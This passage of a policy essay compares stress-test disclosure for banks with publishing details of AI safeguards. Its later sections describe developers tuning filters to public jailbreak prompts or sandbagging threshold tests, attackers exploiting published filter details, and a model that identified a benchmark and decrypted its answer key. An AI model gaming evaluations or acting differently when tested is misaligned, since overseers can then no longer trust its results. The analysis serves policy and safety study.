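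These rules use a single cutoff. Leitner and Williams show that no scheme that divides the scores into separate ranges does better, but some stranger schemes can. For example, the regulator might give the same encouraging message for its very highest scores and a few of its very lowest, so that a bank that hears it still can't be sure of passing. Leitner and Williams call the best scheme "single-peaked", because it recommends the most caution for scores near the pass mark and less for scores further away on either side. A regulator would probably struggle to defend this in public, since it would have to encourage a bank to buy an asset that its own model rates as terrible.

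### Published examples and crowded portfolios

Worked examples are a compromise between secrecy and publication, but Leitner and Williams warn that they can push banks toward the same holdings. The Federal Reserve (2019) released examples of this kind, which showed projected losses on hypothetical portfolios. It started with corporate loans and credit cards, whose models had accounted for about half of all projected loan losses in the previous year's test.

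We can see why from the earlier numbers. Under the secret easy test, the good asset is worth 0.72 to the bank if the bank passes, but the bank has a 30% chance of failing and losing 1. Its expected gain is 0.7 × 0.72 − 0.3 × 1, or about 0.20. If the regulator has published an example portfolio that is certain to pass, the bank will prefer to copy it even if it is worth only 0.21, less than a third of what the bank's own choice would earn if it passed. Every other bank can make the same calculation, so even banks that know of better loans in their own markets may copy the example, which creates the danger of shared losses that Barr described. Leitner and Williams say an extension of their theory would suggest this result, but they do not prove it. Publishing a wider range of examples would probably make the banks' portfolios more varied, but each example would also reveal more about the equations.

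In a preliminary draft, *Optimal Stress Tests and Diversification*, Dogra and Rhee (2017) formally derive a similar danger, but from publishing banks' results. In their model, the regulator understands one kind of crisis and can recognise the banks that would survive it, but it can't distinguish banks that have prepared for a different crisis from bad banks. If it publishes what it knows, investors become wary of both, so sound banks prepare for the crisis the regulator understands, which leaves the system badly exposed to the other one. Dogra and Rhee find that publishing never does harm once banks have chosen their projects, but that a regulator would often do better to commit in advance to staying silent in some conditions. They also find that a less precise test can be preferable, because if some bad banks pass, failing is weaker evidence that a bank is bad, and more banks can prepare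 for the other crisis.

### Models and results, banks and the public

Publishing a test's results has different costs from publishing the model behind it, because investors see the results after the bank has chosen its portfolio, whereas the bank can use a published model to choose it. *Stress tests and information disclosure* (Goldstein and Leitner, 2018) studies a cost of publishing results called the Hirshleifer effect. People can insure one another against bad luck only while nobody knows who has been unlucky, so publishing the results can prevent that insurance.

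In the model, a bank suffers a loss if its cash falls below a critical level, say 1. It can protect itself by selling its risky assets for a fixed amount of cash. Suppose four banks have assets worth 1.6, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6 on average. If investors can't tell the banks apart, they will pay 1.0 for any bank's assets, and all four banks are safe. If the regulator publishes each bank's value, investors will pay the three weaker banks less than the 1.0 they need, so in normal times like these the regulator does best to publish nothing.

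In bad times, the strongest bank's assets might be worth only 1.2. The average is then 0.9, so disclosing nothing protects no bank, and full disclosure protects only the strongest. The regulator can do better by giving a good grade to the banks at 1.2, 0.9 and 0.9, whose average is exactly 1.0, and a bad grade to the bank at 0.6. Three banks are then safe. If banks already know their own values, Goldstein and Leitner find that the regulator generally has to disclose more, because a strong bank will refuse to sell at a price that mostly helps the weak ones. None of this depends on banks gaming the test, and a regulator could sensibly publish its results and hide its model, as the Federal Reserve did for years.

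The effects of disclosure also depend on who receives it. Leitner and Williams point out that Goldstein and Leitner (2022), in *Stress Test Disclosure*, distinguish between revealing the models to banks and revealing them to the public. In Leitner and Williams's theory, only the bank reacts to what the regulator discloses, so all the harm from gaming comes from the bank's knowledge. A regulator that gave its model to banks in confidence would suffer all of that harm without getting any public scrutiny. If it instead gave the model to independent reviewers who kept it from the banks, they could check it for errors without encouraging gaming. People often treat scrutiny and gaming as inseparable because full publication reaches both audiences at once.

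### How far the assumptions hold

Leitner and Williams assume that the regulator keeps to its announced policy. This is hard, because a secret test works best with a pass mark that the regulator will sometimes regret. Once a bank has bought an asset without knowing its score, the purchase suggests that the asset is good, and the regulator will be tempted to pass the bank even if its score is slightly too low. In the 2020 draft, they show that secrecy still beats full publication if the regulator always gives in to this temptation. Partial disclosure depends more on the regulator's commitment. A regulator that sees a high score would rather say nothing, because silence makes the bank more careful, but once banks suspect this, they can no longer learn anything from silence. Leitner and Williams think it reasonable to expect commitment in a test that the regulator repeats every year. However,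 their theory covers only one test, and over several years a bank could learn a good deal about a secret model from its own results.

They also assume that a bank either passes or fails, whereas the stress capital buffer rises by degrees. Uncertainty can still make the bank cautious, but the regulator has no single pass mark to lower.

The case for secrecy depends on the bank knowing more than the regulator, since secrecy is meant to make the bank act on that knowledge. In one numerical example with a fixed pass mark, Leitner and Williams vary the quality of the regulator's model by mixing pure noise into an accurate score. Secrecy is better when noise makes up between 7% and 66% of the mixture, and publication is better outside that range. A regulator with a very accurate model hardly needs the bank's knowledge, while a very noisy model leads the bank to avoid too many good assets for fear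 of failing. The bank's knowledge may also depend on the policy. Publication could lead banks to neglect their own models, as Barr fears, but under secrecy a bank may spend its research money on guessing what the test will reward, which doesn't improve safety.

Part of the argument is relevant to AI, because a developer usually knows more about its own model than an outside evaluator does. Leitner and Williams apply the argument to a company's board, which might hide its opinions while a manager writes a plan and use them only to reject a bad one. By the same reasoning, an evaluator could refuse to tell a developer exactly which attacks it will try on a safeguard. The argument doesn't support a developer hiding the details of its safeguards from the evaluator. It also assumes that the bank can't influence a given asset's score. Zhao, in *Regulatory Model Secrecy and Bank Reporting Discretion*,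 studies a bank that can manipulate its report to the regulator, which is closer to the position of a developer that runs most of its own tests.

Finally, nobody in the theory is trying to make the asset fail. Publishing the regulator's equations changes which assets the bank buys, but an asset with w = 0.6 is still worth 0.6 in a crisis. An AI safeguard, by contrast, can become weaker when its details are published. Attackers also have no test to fail, so a regulator can't influence them through the pass mark or the cost of failing.

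## What happened when stress tests were published or predictable

Theory shows when banks would game a published test, but not how much. The closest precedent for full publication is a test that a US regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), ran on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac from 2002 to 2008. In mid-2008 these two companies held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of US home loans. OFHEO published the whole test, and both companies reported enough capital to pass it every quarter. In September 2008 the government took them over as insolvent, and they eventually received $187.5 billion from the Treasury.

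### How the OFHEO test set capital

A 1992 law required OFHEO to make the test public and specific enough for anyone with the right data to run it. Frame, Gerardi and Willen's *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* recounts that OFHEO printed every scenario, equation and estimated parameter in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. OFHEO's acting director told Congress in 1999 that the model "can't be a black box". He wanted the companies to be able to anticipate their capital requirements, and investors to be able to evaluate the model.

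The test measured how much capital each company would need to survive ten bad years. Every quarter, OFHEO forecast how many borrowers with mortgages then on the company's books would default or repay early in each of the next 40 quarters. The forecast took into account factors such as the loan's age, its size relative to the value of the house, and the chance that the borrower now owed more than the house was worth. OFHEO assumed that house prices would follow the path they had taken in Texas and its neighbouring states from 1984 to 1993. It ran the test once with a sharp rise in interest rates and once with a sharp fall, used the worse result, and added 30% for management and operations risk. Regardless of the result, each company also had to hold capital equal to at least 2.5% of the assets on its balance sheet plus 0.45% of the loans it only guaranteed.

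### Running the test again with newer data

Frame and colleagues studied the part of the test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three-quarters of the companies' business. OFHEO had estimated its parameters from loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never re-estimated them. Using commercial loan records, the researchers compared three versions of the model. The first was the published version. The second kept OFHEO's equations but re-estimated the parameters every quarter from the latest seven years of data. The third also took account of credit scores, proof of income, local unemployment and county house prices.

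They first gave each version the house prices and interest rates that actually occurred, so that any remaining error came from the model and not the scenario. The share of loans defaulting within two years was about 2.0% at the end of 2007 and 2.5% in 2008, but the published model predicted about 0.5% for both years. Re-estimating the parameters cut the errors after 2006 by about half. The old parameters had become badly wrong about borrowers with small down payments. In data from before 2000, a borrower whose loan was more than 90% of the house's value was about four times as likely to default as one whose loan was less than 60%. In data from 2001 to 2008, the ratio was 16.

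The researchers then ran the ten-year test with OFHEO's own scenario and compared the projected losses with the 0.45% minimum for guarantees:

| Version of the model | When projected losses passed 0.45% | Projected losses at the takeover |
|---|---|---|
| As published | Third quarter of 2008 | 0.51% |
| Re-estimated every quarter | Fourth quarter of 2007 | 1.70% |
| Re-estimated, with extra variables | Near the end of 2007 | 3.70% |

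The published version gave no warning until the quarter in which the companies failed. Routine re-estimation would have given about nine months.

The other fault was the house-price scenario. Prices in it fell by 11% from peak to trough, while actual prices fell by almost 18%. OFHEO's scenario also had prices rising by 2% over the first ten quarters, when new loans are at growing risk of default. Given the actual fall in prices, the version with extra variables projected losses of 0.67% as early as the third quarter of 2006, two years before the takeover. No regulator in 2006 could have known that price path, though. Frame and colleagues accept that a test isn't flawed just because reality turned out worse than its scenario, but they think it fair to criticise the initial rise. Nine months is therefore a better estimate than two years of the time OFHEO lost through neglect.

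Updating the test would not have fixed all its flaws. It covered only loans already on the books, but more than half of the companies' loans that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007. Even the improved versions implied that the companies could have survived the same crash with no capital if it had come two years earlier, which Frame and colleagues find implausible.

### Whether publication caused the failure

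Barr (2025), in *Statement on Stress Test Proposal*, uses OFHEO's case to argue against publishing the Federal Reserve's models. He points out that OFHEO took more than five years to get its test through public comment and then never updated the models. Frame and colleagues partly support him, suggesting that publishing every parameter made the model cumbersome to change, weakened OFHEO's incentive to keep developing it, and turned the test into a compliance exercise.

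OFHEO did change the rule, though. *Risk-Based Capital Regulation Amendment* (2006) lists two amendments in 2002 and one in 2003, and proposes more. OFHEO issued technical amendments that December, about six months after the proposal. It also had a faster procedure for new products, which let it decide how the test would treat them before taking public comments. But the 2006 proposal was meant to leave capital requirements unchanged, and OFHEO put off changes to the equations for how much the companies would lose on a defaulted loan. The public comment process was evidently fast enough for a regulator to update its parameters once in six years.

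Politics probably mattered at least as much. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac spent $172.4 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007, and OFHEO depended on Congress for its budget every year. OFHEO could not spend its 2005 budget until its director was replaced, a condition that Frame and colleagues describe as a response to its investigation of Fannie Mae's accounts. Keeping the model secret would not have protected OFHEO from this pressure. The law also limited its choice of scenario, so publication can't explain why the scenario was too mild. The Federal Reserve doesn't rely on Congress for its annual budget, so it is better placed to update a published model, but it would still have to be willing to do so.

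There is little sign that outsiders caught the test's mistakes, though supporters of openness can argue that they could have. Frame and colleagues mention nobody who pointed out the outdated parameters before the crisis, and the outside reviews they cite were no help. In 2002, the prominent economists Joseph Stiglitz, Jonathan Orszag and Peter Orszag concluded in a paper series named after Fannie Mae that a company meeting the standard had an "effectively zero" risk of insolvency. *OFHEO's Risk-Based Capital Stress Test* (2002), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, examined one of the test's worst weaknesses, its exclusion of future loans. The auditors advised against including them because the assumptions would be speculative and would complicate the model.

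Outsiders had the equations but not the companies' loan-by-loan records, so they had trouble comparing the predictions with actual defaults. Readers of a system card are in much the same position if a developer explains how its filter works but doesn't publish the filter's error rates. Publication did help after the failure, because Frame and colleagues could test OFHEO's actual parameters instead of guessing them.

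### Whether the companies gamed the test

Frame and colleagues write that disclosure would have allowed the two companies to take on risks the model captured poorly. They don't show that the companies did so, and some of their evidence suggests that they didn't.

The companies had little to gain from a better test result. From 2003 to 2007, Freddie Mac's requirement under the test stayed below 2.0% of its assets, while its statutory minimum was between 3.0% and 4.5%, so a better result would not have let it hold less capital. Fannie Mae's position is less clear, because its corrected accounts show that its capital in 2003 was almost exactly equal to the test's requirement.

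If the companies had gamed the test, they would probably also have moved toward loans whose risks the model ignored, but they did so only modestly. The 10th-percentile credit score for new loans fell from 650 in 1999 to 625 in 2007. The share of new loans with little or no proof of income rose from almost zero to about 10% in 2003, although lenders may simply have started reporting them. When Frame and colleagues added credit scores and proof of income to the model, its forecasts barely changed. Unemployment and local house prices made much more difference. The test therefore probably became outdated for the most part, which supports Barr's worry about models that change too slowly but provides little evidence about gaming.

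### Banks that run the test themselves

The best measurements of gaming come from Europe, where the banks have much more control over the test. The European Banking Authority (EBA) sets the scenario and a common method, but each bank projects its losses with its own models. Supervisors then compare these projections with results from their own models and may ask for changes.

Niepmann and Stebunovs (2018), in *Modeling Your Stress Away*, compared the EBA's 2014 and 2016 stress tests. They couldn't see the banks' models, so they inferred them from the loss rates the EBA published for each bank, country and type of loan. For each year, they estimated how a bank's projected losses responded to economic growth, unemployment and inflation. They could then calculate the losses the bank would have projected in 2016 if it had kept its 2014 model.

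The banks that the change of scenario would have hurt most were the ones whose model changes reduced their losses most. On average, keeping the 2014 models would have raised a bank's projected losses by the equivalent of 1.7% of its common equity. For the ten banks that benefited most from the model changes, the figure was 15%. For a bank with $60 billion of common equity, like the one in the earlier examples, these amounts are about $1 billion and $9 billion. With the 2014 models, projected credit losses across all the banks would have been around 28% higher, according to the same researchers' summary, *How EU banks modelled their stress away* (2018).

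A bank may have good reasons to change its model, so a lower loss projection does not prove gaming. Investors' reactions help to distinguish gaming from legitimate changes. When the 2016 results came out, share prices rose more at banks whose model changes had reduced their projected losses more, but the cost of insuring against default also rose more at those banks. If investors had thought the loans were safer, the insurance should have become cheaper. Niepmann and Stebunovs conclude that investors expected lower capital requirements, which would be good for shareholders and bad for the banks' lenders.

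The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The main comparison has only 50 observations, and the inferred models use just three economic variables. The researchers adjust for changes in the riskiness of each bank's loans, but their measure of riskiness comes partly from the banks' own models. The estimated effects of the new scenario and the new model also both depend on an estimate of what the 2014 model would have projected for the 2016 scenario. If that estimate is too high, the scenario will look harsher and the model change more generous than they really were, and this error alone could create some of the correlation. The 15% figure is especially likely to be exaggerated, because the researchers picked the ten banks with the largest estimated effects. Overall, the banks' models predicted actual losses about as well in 2016 as in 2014.

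Other studies that Niepmann and Stebunovs review suggest that the problem extends beyond one test. Behn and colleagues found that German banks underestimated default rates after regulators let them use their own models to set capital. Loans made under that system had lower risk weights but defaulted more often. Plosser and Santos found that US banks with little capital gave lower estimates of risk on corporate loans. However, Philippon and colleagues found no sign that the 2011 and 2014 European tests favoured banks of a particular size or type of ownership.

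An AI developer that runs its own safety tests could similarly choose methods that give good results. Niepmann and Stebunovs could detect this kind of gaming in the European case only because the EBA published detailed results for every bank.

### Gaming a test whose equations are secret

US banks also gamed the Federal Reserve's stress test before the Fed published its models. *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (Barr, 2025) describes how some banks in the late 2010s used temporary "macro hedges", which were cheap because investors thought a recession as deep as the test's was very unlikely. The hedges cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars until supervisors dealt with the problem. The banks didn't need the Fed's equations to do this, because they could guess roughly what the scenario would be.

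The results were also becoming predictable. Glasserman and Tangirala, whose work Niepmann and Stebunovs also review, found an almost perfect correlation between banks' projected losses in the 2013 and 2014 US tests. Gallardo and colleagues found that as results stabilised, the more sophisticated banks managed the capital they held above the minimum more aggressively. This supports Barr's prediction that banks will hold less spare capital when they can predict the test. The predictability of the results also means the earlier secrecy was only partial, so publishing the equations may have less effect than a comparison with complete secrecy would suggest.

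### What nobody has measured

The Federal Reserve's 2025 economic analysis cites research on window-dressing and on similarities between large banks' portfolios, but it does not quantify the effect of gaming. Barr objected to this omission when he voted against the proposal. The Federal Reserve could have attempted a rough estimate, since it collects detailed loan data and the banks' own loss projections. It could have looked for loans on which its model projects smaller losses than the banks do, and calculated how much capital the banks would save by making more of them.

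As a further precaution, the Federal Reserve proposed measuring the trading positions of banks with large trading businesses on any date it chooses in a full year, instead of a date within five months. A bank would find it harder to look safe for a whole year than for a few months. The Federal Reserve expects the change to reduce window-dressing, but again does not estimate by how much.

There is fairly strong evidence that banks exploit whatever control they have over a test, but only weak evidence about how much more they would do so if the regulator published its model. None of these studies follows the same banks before and after publication. The Federal Reserve's reform should eventually make such a comparison possible, but the Federal Reserve (2026) has kept existing capital buffers in place until 2027, so the published models have not yet determined any bank's requirement. The European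 results are the most relevant to AI, and they give more reason to have outsiders check the tests developers run on themselves than to keep descriptions of safeguards secret.

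## Who could exploit published details of AI safeguards

In the dispute over stress tests, the regulator held the secret information, and the banks it tested were the ones likely to exploit it. AI developers usually hold the secret information themselves, because they build the safeguards and decide how much to publish. In its Preparedness Framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), OpenAI promises information about the safeguards on high-risk models but allows itself to redact or summarise it "to protect intellectual property or safety".

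This difference gives reasons both for and against disclosure. The Federal Reserve hid its equations from the companies it supervised, whereas a developer that hides how its filter works keeps the details from the people trying to check on it. The developer also benefits if the filter is poor and nobody finds out. But more parties could use the details to do harm, including the developer, people who want to misuse the model, rival companies, and possibly the model itself.

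### The developer

Developers can exploit published tests of their own safeguards. If an outside group publishes the prompts it uses to test filters, a developer can train its filter on them and score well without getting better at stopping other attacks. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a test from an industry consortium, gives this as one reason to withhold exact prompts. The more prompts are public, the harder it is to show that a developer has not trained on them. A developer may even train on them by accident, since it collects much of its data from the web.

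Suppose a test has 1,000 harmful prompts, 800 of them public, and a filter misses 10% of such prompts in general. The developer trains the filter until it misses only 1% of the public ones. It now misses 8 public prompts and 20 unpublished ones, or 2.8% of the test, although it still misses 10% of new prompts. The tester can detect this by comparing the two groups, but only if the unpublished prompts are different enough from the public ones. The Federal Reserve's bank stress tests had a similar problem. In 2017, researchers at the Office of Financial Research, part of the US Treasury, found a "nearly perfect linear relationship" between banks' loan-loss rates in the two recessions the tests then used, according to the Risk.net column *DFAST monoculture is its own test*. The second recession therefore added little information, as would unpublished prompts that follow the same template as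 the public ones.

A developer can also work around a known threshold. Suppose its policy requires stronger safeguards once a model can solve half of a set of hacking tasks, and a new model solves 52%. The developer could give the model less time per task so that it solves only 49%, then report that it is below the threshold. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, connect such behaviour to Goodhart's law, the economists' adage that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. They accept that this is a reason not to disclose the measures a developer uses, and know of no good parallel in computer security. They still see important benefits in disclosure, because outsiders can't properly understand a system without knowing what its makers optimised it for.

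The duty to publish may also lead a developer to test less. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) warns that developers may avoid examining their own practices too closely if they would have to disclose unfavourable findings. Keeping prompts hidden does not prevent this, because a developer can still avoid a bad result by not running the test.

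### People who want to misuse the model

Someone trying to misuse a model would like to know which requests its filters cover, how suspicious a request must look before they block it, and what makes staff investigate an account. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) treats a general list of safeguards as low-risk, but warns that precise details, such as the sets of attack prompts that testers used, could help adversaries develop better attacks. Charnock and colleagues also distinguish training methods that shape a model's behaviour from safeguards that catch particular violations. Describing the training will generally not reveal a specific weakness, but describing a filter or monitoring system might.

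An attacker can also learn a lot without published details by sending requests and seeing what gets blocked. Publishing them mainly reduces the number of attempts an attacker needs, and how much this matters depends on the other safeguards. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 gets past a filter, and the company closes an account after 20 blocked requests. An attacker would need about 50 accounts on average. If published details raised the success rate to one in 50, the attacker would need about three. A company that checks its customers' identities has a good chance of noticing someone who opens 50 accounts, but probably not someone who opens three. If the company never closes accounts, the attacker can keep trying either way, and secrecy only slows them down.

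There is some evidence that inside knowledge helps people find weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. UK and US government testers also found weaknesses after Anthropic and OpenAI gave them non-public versions of their filters, and the companies used the findings to strengthen their safeguards. These testers were skilled and had access to the systems as well as information, and nobody ran the same exercise with equally skilled outsiders. The results therefore don't show how much a published description alone would help.

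The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, found that attacks on safeguards were succeeding less often than before, but still relatively often. When a filter has many weaknesses, attackers will find some without help, so secrecy protects little. As weaknesses become rarer, hints about where to look become more useful to attackers. A developer with a very good filter may therefore have a better reason to withhold details than one with a poor filter, although the developer with the poor filter will probably be more eager to withhold them.

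### Rival companies

Rivals can copy published safeguards. Charnock and colleagues mention several commercial secrets that disclosure might also reveal, including where in its training process a company uses its own models and whether it has started to train a new one. Copying safeguards is mostly good for the public, because a rival that copies a better filter becomes safer. But a company may spend less on safeguards if competitors can take the results for free. Technology companies have long made the same argument against openness in computer security, but Hall and colleagues point out that growing openness there does not seem to have crippled the industry.

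A rival can also use published information to justify doing less. Suppose one developer discloses that experts review 90% of the changes to its training system, and another discloses 40%. A third, which reviews 70%, can now cut back to 40% and say that it matches industry practice. Charnock and colleagues call this a marginal risk argument. They also acknowledge that developers might treat a list of recommended disclosures, including the one in their paper, as a ceiling. Disclosure could instead raise standards if companies compete to look the most responsible. The paper is conceptual and doesn't measure either effect. Secrecy would not reliably prevent companies from lowering their standards, because a company that can't see its rivals' practices can assume that they are worse.

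Some disclosures could make rivals move faster. If a company reveals that it has shifted much of its computing power to automated AI research, others may feel they have to follow. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing summary figures and giving regulators the exact ones. For information about how new models are related to older ones, they suggest a short delay before publication. A delay works well against rivals because commercial information loses its value quickly, but it works less well against people who want to misuse a model, because they can use a description of a safeguard for as long as the safeguard stays the same.

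### The model

The last party that could exploit these details is the AI model itself, which has no equivalent in banking. If a system card explains how a company tests for deception or monitors its agents, the explanation may end up in a later model's training data, or a model with web access may look it up while it works.

A model has already used published material to get round a test. In early 2026, Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, which tests whether a model can find obscure facts online. The model inferred from a question's unusual structure that it might come from a test, identified which one, and used publicly available code and files to decrypt the answers to all 1,266 questions (The Decoder, *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test*; OECD, *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key*, 2026).

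After improving its method for detecting unintended solutions, Anthropic found three more, and counting them as wrong lowered the model's best score only from 83.97% to 83.73%. When several copies of the model worked together, the company found 11 such solutions. It blocked the leaked material and reran those questions, and the model still got eight right. Safety tests are harder to correct. If a model recognises an honesty test and behaves well only during it, its result looks the same as an honest model's, and the developer has no wrong answer to mark. METR found in August 2026 that OpenAI agents that misbehaved during an evaluation seemed to focus mainly on how the scoring worked.

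A model's knowledge of its safeguards does harm only if the model has an aim that its developer would want to stop, and nobody can yet rule that out with confidence. Developers can remove their own safety documents from training data and block access to them during tests, but removing every news story, paper and forum post that discusses them is much harder. Secrecy is also an incomplete defence because a model can suspect a test from the way a question is written, as Claude Opus 4.6 did before it worked out which test it was in. Models that help write a company's monitoring software may see details that no outsider does, so the company has to control what its models can read internally as well as what it publishes.

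### The dispute over secrecy as protection

Security researchers argued about secrecy long before AI. In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy steals its design. Only the key, a short secret that users can change, has to stay hidden. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, later wrote: "The enemy knows the system being used". The US standards agency NIST still follows this principle when it chooses new encryption methods. Entrants in its competitions must publish their full designs, and researchers everywhere try to break them before people rely on them.

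Open-source software, whose code anyone can read, is the usual precedent for openness outside cryptography. Its supporters argue that if enough people look at the code, someone will find each flaw. Hall and colleagues cite the security expert Bruce Schneier's caveat that open code is safer only if people study it and the developers fix the flaws that are found. They also concede that hiding a well-built system makes it harder to attack, but they object to relying on secrecy because it creates a false sense of security and, in their field's experience, leads companies to build weaker systems over time.

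Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, turn part of this experience into a mathematical theory. (Sunoo Park is also one of Hall's co-authors, so the two papers are not independent.) In their model, good hackers report the flaws they find, and bad hackers exploit them. Each hacker chooses whether to examine an open system or a closed one, and the closed one costs more to examine. The chance that hacker i is the first to find a flaw depends on everyone's skill, s:

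chance of finding it first = w(s_i) ÷ (sum of w(s_j) for all hackers j examining that system)

Here w is a weight that increases with skill. Good and bad hackers are equally skilled on average, but bad hackers tend to earn more from a flaw because using it for crime can bring in far more money than a company typically pays for a report.

Suppose ten equally skilled hackers, eight good and two bad, each choose whether to look for a flaw in an open system or a closed one. Finding a flaw first is worth $30,000 to a good hacker and $100,000 to a bad one. The open system costs nothing to examine, and the closed one costs $35,000. No good hacker will spend $35,000 to gain $30,000, so all eight examine the open system. If both bad hackers examine the closed system, each has a 50% chance of finding the flaw first and expects to make $50,000 − $35,000 = $15,000. Neither will switch to the open system,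 where a bad hacker would be one of nine and would expect only about $11,000. A good hacker therefore finds the open system's flaw first, and a bad hacker finds the closed system's. The split is less clear when rewards vary from person to person, but Park and Park prove that, with enough hackers, a bad hacker is always more likely to be the first to find the flaw in the closed system than in the open one.

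The theory only partly fits AI safeguards. Park and Park's definition of openness includes promising not to sue researchers and paying them for reports, so a developer could get some of the benefit without publishing its filter's details. The theory also needs plenty of good hackers who can examine the open system with little effort, but the law prevents them from testing some safeguards. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that in the United States it is illegal to generate child sexual abuse material even to test a model, while offenders work together to get round safeguards that developers typically describe only in general terms. Most importantly, the theory leaves out how long the developer takes to fix a flaw after somebody finds it.

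This omission matters because a filter that has learned from examples has no equivalent of Kerckhoffs's key. An owner can replace a stolen key within minutes, but when someone learns that a filter misses a certain kind of request, the developer has to collect examples, retrain the filter, and check that the new version doesn't block too many harmless requests. The filter's internal numbers can't serve as a key, because even if they stay secret, attackers can learn about the filter by using it. Hall and colleagues cite the AI researcher Sam Marks, who draws on a comparison by Jeff Kaufman to argue that AI may have more in common with biosecurity than with computer security. In biosecurity, people often can't fix a weakness quickly after someone publishes it.

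The time needed to repair a flaw affects whether a developer should publish the details of its filter. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company uses a model for 12 months. If the details are secret, attackers find a flaw after six months and researchers find it after ten. If the details are public, researchers find the flaw after two months and attackers after three. Researchers tell only the developer.

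| Time needed for repair | Months open to attack, details secret | Months open to attack, details public |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 4.5 | 0 |
| Six months | 6 | 5 |
| No repair before the model retires | 6 | 9 |

Openness is much better when repairs are quick, and worse when the developer can't repair the flaw at all. Between these extremes, a developer might be able to block a whole subject for a few weeks while it retrains the filter, although this would inconvenience legitimate users. Ordinary software is also moving toward the slower rows of the table. Park and Park describe a backlog of known flaws that is growing because AI tools now find them faster than people can fix them. They expect this trend to strengthen their conclusion about who finds flaws first, but it also makes each discovery more dangerous.

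The two sides' positions are closer than their slogans. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) concludes that "security through obscurity" will not work for AI, but it recommends telling the people who can fix a specific vulnerability before telling everyone else. Sidhpurwala and colleagues, who work at the open-source software company Red Hat, want system cards to list safety flaws that developers have fixed, with standard identifiers like those used for ordinary software flaws. The jailbreak benchmark from MLCommons combines public summaries with controlled access to the detailed evidence. Hall and colleagues themselves say their principles don't require a developer to disclose every detail.

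Kerckhoffs's principle is best read as advice to designers, who should build safeguards on the assumption that attackers will learn how they work, whether from a system card, a leak or experiments. A developer can follow this advice and still withhold details of a flaw it hasn't fixed. But if a developer says it can't publish even the general design of a safeguard, readers have reason to suspect that the safeguard relies too much on secrecy.

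### Which of the banking worries carry over

AI developers can tune their safeguards to published tests in almost the same way that banks can tune to stress tests. The Federal Reserve once warned that full disclosure of its stress tests could let banks improve their results "without materially changing their risk profile", according to Compliance Alliance's *Oops! All Answer Key*. Similarly, a filter trained on public test prompts can score better without making the AI system materially safer. AI developers have more opportunity to do this than US banks because they usually run the tests themselves. However, the remedy is simpler for AI, because an evaluator can write new prompts for every test without asking for public comment, while the Federal Reserve has to consult before it makes a material change to its models.

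The worry that everyone will copy one design is weaker for now. Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, was warning of a "model monoculture" in 2013, according to the Risk.net column. In 2011, Bill Dudley of the New York Fed had compared a regulator that tells banks exactly how to run a test to a parent who solves all of a child's homework problems and never learns whether the child could have solved them alone. The Federal Reserve relied partly on banks' own tests to avoid this, but reforms in 2019 freed most banks from having to run them. The Systemic Risk Centre (2026) recommends that banks and supervisors each build their own models.

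Banks copy the Federal Reserve's model because it determines how much capital they need, whereas AI developers have no equivalent official filter to satisfy. They could still converge on similar safeguards if regulators, insurers or large customers treated one company's published design as the standard. A method that got past one filter might then get past them all. Regulators could reduce this risk by specifying what a safeguard has to achieve and leaving the design to the developer.

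The Risk.net column raises another problem that applies to AI, which is that a published design is hard to check without results. Since 2020, the Federal Reserve has published results for only one recession at a time and has tested most banks every other year, so outsiders can no longer repeat the 2017 analysis. They now have the equations but lack some of the data they would need to see whether banks are imitating those equations. OFHEO's test had the same problem, as do system cards that give no error rates.

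Fixed rules are less of a problem for safeguards than for the tests and policies around them, because a developer can change a filter without public comment. A benchmark has to stay the same for some time so that people can compare this year's models with last year's, which gives developers longer to tune their models to it. Laws and industry standards can also be hard to change. Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing*, which summarises case studies of testing in eight fields, reports that experts in all eight found early design choices difficult to scale down or undo.

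Developers can't take back details they have published, but the damage depends on what those details are. A description of a filter becomes less useful to attackers once the developer replaces the filter, unless the new one has the same weakness. A test prompt loses much of its value as soon as it is public, so the evaluator has to replace it. Text about how developers monitor their models may stay in training data for years and reach future models.

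Unsolicited feedback will tend to make filters more lenient, a counterpart to Barr's "one-way ratchet". Users complain when a filter blocks a harmless request, but a person who gets harmful help from a model has no reason to report it. Developers can correct for this by paying people to look for failures.

The banks' due-process argument mostly doesn't apply to AI safeguards. A bank can reasonably ask to see an equation that decides its legal obligations, but someone who wants to build a weapon has no similar claim to see the filter that stops them. Ordinary users have a claim, though a weaker one than a bank's, when a filter wrongly blocks their work or a company closes their account. A developer could usually meet that claim by explaining which subjects it restricts and offering an appeal, without revealing the filter's thresholds.

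Microsoft also commissioned a paper on bank stress tests. In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, Kathryn Judge concludes that the tests' benefits and difficulties depend on the conditions in which regulators run them. The first US test, in 2009, was rigorous and credible largely because Congress had already given the Treasury $700 billion, which it could use to rescue any bank that failed the test and couldn't raise money from investors. Judge explains that regulators hesitate to run a public test that might reveal bad news unless they can contain the consequences.

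Microsoft's summary groups stress tests with cybersecurity as fields where a test may serve mainly to provide information about risk and less to trigger enforcement. That description fits the nonbinding test Barr wants better than it fits the current American one. Judge's point about 2009 is more useful for AI. The nearest equivalent to the Treasury's money would be a way to keep a product safe after a bad result, such as an older model that can take over the affected requests or a stricter filter ready to switch on. A developer without either has a strong reason to keep the result quiet, and may also be right that publishing it would be dangerous.

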